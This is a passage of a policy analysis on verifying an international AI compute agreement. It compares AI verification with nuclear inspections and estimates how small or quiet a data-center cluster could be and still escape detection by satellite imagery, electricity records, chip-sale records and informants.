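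These cases all became public, so they can't show how often governments miss a site completely. Baker doubts that many nuclear programs have remained secret, because states want their weapons to deter others and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. A state with a secret AI cluster might have less reason to reveal it, since it could benefit from the computing without anyone knowing.

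Governments also appear able to rule out large violations from a distance. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in February 2023. Morić and Korda report that in January 2025 US officials still had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. But years of inspections and data exchanges had already shown those officials where Russia kept its launchers, and an agreement on AI would start without comparable knowledge.

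### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. A working AI chip emits only heat and ordinary electronic noise. The difference is greatest once the material or chips have been removed. The IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. If a state emptied a secret data center before inspectors arrived, they would find no comparable residue, only empty racks and oversized chillers.

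Radiation has been less useful for finding hidden sites than this suggests. It played no part in Lewis's account of how the United States found Natanz. According to Glaser and Niemeyer, centrifuge plants release so little material that it quickly becomes undetectable. Plants that extract plutonium release a telltale gas, krypton-85, but a worldwide network able to detect a small plant would be prohibitively expensive. Gas from a large declared plant could also mask the small plant's emissions. Similarly, an undeclared data center in Ulanqab could be hidden among dozens of declared ones.

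In one respect, large AI data centers are easier to find than centrifuge plants, because they need a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Centrifuge plants need little electricity and no cooling equipment, so they are well suited to underground construction. Large AI data centers are closer to reactors in this respect. Glaser and Niemeyer put the smallest reactor useful for a weapons program at about 30 MW of heat, less than many AI data centers give off. They consider reactors easy to recognize from above, but analysts struggle to tell an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud site.

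A suspicious building is also weaker evidence of a violation under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. Few industries need a reactor, so an undeclared one is close to proof of a violation. But thousands of companies have data centers, so an accuser would still have to show that an undeclared one contains enough restricted chips to break the agreement.

Chips are hard to track once buyers resell them, but commercial sales also create records that no secret weapons program would have. Nvidia's invoices, Supermicro's serial numbers and shippers' customs forms all existed before investigators knew anything was wrong. Investigators lose this advantage when a state makes its own chips and uses them at home.

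### Public findings as evidence

A government that has found a violation still has to convince others, often without revealing how it knows. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of national intelligence, which third parties find hard to check. Publishing the original evidence can reveal what a government's satellites are able to see. The abilities of the class of satellite behind the picture in Trump's tweet had been secret, and outsiders worked them out from that picture alone.

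Morić and Korda argue that a state could use commercial satellite images to accuse a violator in public without disclosing anything about its own satellites. The United States gave the IAEA coordinates at Natanz, and the agency bought its own images. Under an AI agreement, a state could similarly pass on a data center's location it learned from an informant and let others count the chillers in commercial images.

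Officials already seem to welcome public analysts' help. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, encouraged them to keep looking for Chinese missile silos, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile*. In *Why Isn’t the Government Telling Us About Chinese Nuclear Weapons?*, the Heritage Foundation complained that private researchers, rather than the government, had told Americans about the silo fields.

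Public evidence can also fail to settle a dispute. China never announced what it was building at Yumen and Hami, and some people suggested the silos were windmills. Kristensen and Korda (2021) answered with their own image analysis and apparent confirmations from US officials. An owner accused of running an undeclared AI cluster could reply more easily, by admitting that the building is a data center and saying that it is used for something else.

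A public finding may not be independent of the government that benefits from it. Lewis believes someone leaked the American intelligence on Natanz to the opposition group, which then presented it as its own. If a state leaked intelligence on AI sites in the same way, other states might count a single source twice, once as secret intelligence and once as open research. Analysts can reduce suspicion that their findings were leaked to them by publishing the images and steps that led them to a site, so that someone in another country can repeat the work.

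Exposure does not guarantee a quick response either. Gerami and Goldschmidt report that the IAEA's board took more than two years after the press conference to find Iran in non-compliance. The fastest builders could take a new AI data center past a gigawatt in that time.

### Limits on commercial images

Public analysts depend on satellite image companies that governments license and pay, and the United States has restricted what these companies sell. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel that were sharper than those available from foreign companies. In late 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to images of the war zone in Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. In March 2025 it temporarily stopped giving Ukraine access to commercial images through a US program.

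Any of these methods could be applied to AI data centers. If the US government restricted images of American sites as sensitive, Epoch might lose the pictures behind many of its estimates, while China would still have its own satellites. The restriction would hurt public analysts and smaller states far more than China, its intended target. It would also make it harder for the United States to show others that it was keeping to an agreement.

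Foreign suppliers provide some protection. Airbus, a European company, competes with Maxar, and Glaser and Niemeyer's 2021 list also includes Israeli satellites with 38-centimeter resolution and Chinese satellites with 50-centimeter resolution. But those companies also answer to governments, and a Chinese supplier would be unlikely to provide pictures of a secret Chinese cluster. Free European images would still be available, but they are too coarse to identify equipment.

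The 1972 rule against interfering with satellites covered only the means of verification each state used itself. Negotiators who wanted independent confirmation of AI sites would have to protect commercial imaging separately, for instance by having each party promise not to restrict images of data centers on its territory.

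## How small or well hidden a cluster must be to escape detection

Most sites that public trackers measure use tens or hundreds of megawatts, but an AI agreement might restrict clusters that need only about 20 kilowatts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a coalition led by the United States and China ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. Seven of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed that limit, and a standard B200 server holds eight.

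Satellites can't find a single server. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate chips through supply chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and open-source research. They consider this practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier AI development takes thousands of them. This argument is good for large clusters but weaker for 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which many ordinary companies could afford.

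### The dispute over size

*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposed deal under which the United States and China would let chipmakers sell only to licensed customers. It argues that most existing chips are in giant data centers that use entire power plants' worth of electricity and are hard to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia would lead to the rest. It cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

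The other 1.5% is still about 300,000 H100e, since companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. That is slightly more than the first cluster at Colossus 2. A commenter on *additional research for plan a* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. That is about as much as all of Colossus 2 has now. A single site that large would be conspicuous, so the estimate is more useful for judging how many chips governments might lose track of than for judging how small a site they could find.

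Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They ask how small a cluster could be before each of three enforcement tasks stops working: keeping new chips away from unmonitored buyers, monitoring chips whose location is known, and finding hidden chips. Controlling new chips should remain feasible because only a few companies make AI chips and their essential parts. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, whatever the size of the cluster. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the size limit falls, because a small hidden facility looks like an ordinary building, employs few people and leaves few records. They think satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e, but might miss smaller ones.

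Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a cluster of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide. The disagreement is about smaller clusters, and whether sales records and informants can find what satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten think such sources can trace most chips to an owner but may not show which building houses them. They also point out that if states controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

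### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

The figure comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but none of the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten put the largest of those four at 3.2 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four is also a small sample. A classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

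Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that small clusters can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place beside a small building. At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in the space of a 12-meter container and needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43% of US commercial buildings have.

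This explains why small sites are harder to recognize, but it doesn't show that the limit is 10 MW. Some of the largest AI data centers don't use cooling towers. Colossus 2 has air-cooled chillers that can each support about 1.65 MW, so a 10 MW site with the same equipment would need only six or seven. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans. A site of either kind could be well above 10 MW and still be hard to recognize.

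More recent evidence suggests that automated recognition is difficult in general. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested how well seven AI models for analyzing images of the Earth's surface could identify types of infrastructure. It used the F1 score, which is 1 only if a model finds every example with no false alarms. A model that found half the data centers and was right about half the buildings it flagged would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.33 and 0.51 for data centers, compared with 0.29 for a baseline that used random features. None scored above 0.20 for substations, which analysts use as a clue to data centers.

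These scores don't refute Clymer's result, because the test trained only a simple final step on top of each model, and a program built specifically to find data centers should do better. The scores also cover all data centers, not just large AI sites. But six of the seven models did worse on data centers with only 30% of the training data, which is a bad sign for finding a kind of building with few known examples.

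The 10 MW figure is therefore a reasonable guess for sites that nobody is hiding, based on one small test and a plausible engineering argument. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or secret intelligence might reveal smaller sites. Hiding a site would make detection less likely at any size, and they think it could leave clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e undetected. Nobody has tested the public trackers against an owner who was trying to hide a site.

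### Megawatts for a given amount of computing

Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW and 10,000 H100e as the same size, which is a rough approximation even for H100s. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so 10,000 would need 13 MW. With other chips, the same computing capacity can need much more or much less power:

| Computing capacity | H100s | Mostly newer Nvidia chips (Colossus 2) | Huawei chips (Horinger) | Google's planned Omaha buildings |
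|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 130 MW | 85 MW | 210 MW | 22 MW |
| 10,000 H100e | 13 MW | 8.5 MW | 21 MW | 2.2 MW |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.3 MW | 0.85 MW | 2.1 MW | 0.22 MW |

The last column is based on a projection for Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power, and expects it to have 904,000 H100e and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. If Google keeps its existing chips, the additional 158 MW would power another 705,000 H100e, or about 4,460 per megawatt.

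Across the whole Omaha site, computing capacity per megawatt would rise 2.7 times in two years, or about 1.65 times a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100e that needs 85 MW with today's Nvidia chips would need less than 10 MW in a little over four years. A cluster that is easy to find today could then be as hard to find as a 10 MW site. Huawei's chips, at least for now, need more power for the same capacity. At the capacity per megawatt that Epoch projects for Horinger's next building, 100,000 H100e would need about 365 MW. A limit in H100e would therefore be easier to check at a site that used only Huawei chips.

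Negotiators could avoid the problem of shrinking sites by setting the limit in megawatts, but the amount of computing they allowed would then grow every year.

Some proposals limit the total number of operations in a training run instead of the size of a cluster. A small cluster can reach such a limit by running for longer. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips run at 50% of their peak 8-bit speed. At that speed, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in several proposals, including those of Anthony Aguirre, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table shows how large a cluster would have to be to reach each limit in a year:

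| Largest training run allowed | Proposed by | Cluster that reaches it in a year | IT power at Colossus 2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 32,000 H100e | 27 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 320 H100e | 0.27 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | 32 H100e | 0.03 MW |

Only the highest limit would require a cluster above 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100e, about the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably, would exceed the lowest limit in 28 hours. That limit is also below what some existing models needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. An agreement with a limit this low would have to rely almost entirely on tracking chips.

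### How many ordinary sites are the same size

A state that looks for smaller clusters also has to rule out many more ordinary data centers. The best count comes from a July 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it estimated there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (with 70% confidence) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 500 above 10 MW comes from the same study.

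The study gives no count for sites above 1 MW, the relevant size for a limit of 1,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 such sites. The lower bound should be 335, because there could be as few as 335 sites above 10 MW. If the number of sites rises steadily as the minimum size falls, the middle of each range implies about 3,400 sites above 1 MW.

These figures are probably too low. Koopmanschap and Barten say the study likely missed data centers that companies run for their own use, as well as many in China. Developers have also built a great deal since 2023. Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* describes a commercial database of over 13,000 data centers in 130 countries. That count fits the range for sites above 0.1 MW, although it includes cryptocurrency sites.

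A government could investigate a thousand sites above 10 MW one by one. It might manage several thousand above 1 MW, but besides known data centers it would have to consider large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, which can draw about as much power. The United States alone has millions of commercial electricity customers that draw roughly 0.1 MW.

Electricity records can shorten the list of possible sites, because computers draw power steadily while offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Wasil and colleagues expect that states would need more precise energy monitoring to detect smaller violations. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions might identify a small cluster, but only from near the building, so they can help a state check a suspected site but not search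 a whole country.

### Combining weak signals

A state can combine these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite images and electricity records work better together because they are independent. Baker and colleagues similarly describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent".

If several signals really are independent, the chance that at least one of them reveals a cluster is:

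chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that one signal reveals it. In an invented example, a cluster has a 30% chance of being noticed in satellite images, 20% in electricity records, 20% in purchase records and 15% through an informant. The combined chance is:

1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85) ≈ 62%

That is more than twice the chance from the best signal alone. But signals are rarely fully independent. A smaller cluster needs less cooling, less electricity, fewer chips and fewer staff, so it is less likely to be noticed in any of these four ways.

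Suppose half the clusters are conspicuous and half are quiet. The four signals have chances of 55%, 36%, 36% and 27% of revealing a conspicuous cluster, and 5%, 4%, 4% and 3% of revealing a quiet one. The average for each signal is the same as before, but the combined results are different:

| Invented example | At least one signal | At least two signals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | 62% | 20% |
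| Dependent signals, all clusters | 51% | 25% |
| Dependent signals, conspicuous clusters | 87% | 50% |
| Dependent signals, quiet clusters | 15% | 1% |

Dependence lowers the overall chance of detection only modestly, from 62% to 51%, but the state would find most of the conspicuous clusters and only 15% of the quiet ones. If the other state could choose which kind to build, 15% would be the better estimate of the chance of detection.

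The last column matters because a single weak signal, which many innocent buildings can produce, rarely justifies an accusation. A state that waits for two signals almost never finds a quiet cluster. Dependence between signals raises the average chance of getting two from 20% to 25%, but the increase comes entirely from conspicuous clusters. A state that judged its methods by how often they gave matching results at known sites would therefore be too confident about finding the rest.

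Baker and colleagues' layers could also fail together. Network taps and power sensors monitor only the chips they are attached to, so finding an undeclared cluster would depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If each independently had a 50% chance of exposing it, their combined chance would be 87.5%. But Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on whether those people can lie convincingly. If a loyal staff made all three layers tend to fail at once, the combined chance could be little better than 50%.

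Repeating a search helps less when each attempt is likely to fail for the same reason. A method with a 5% chance of finding a cluster each month would have a 71% chance over two years, but only if every month were an independent attempt. If analysts missed a building because it had no recognizable cooling equipment, they would probably miss it again the next month. They would be more likely to find it with a new kind of evidence, such as a purchase record, than with more images of the same roof.
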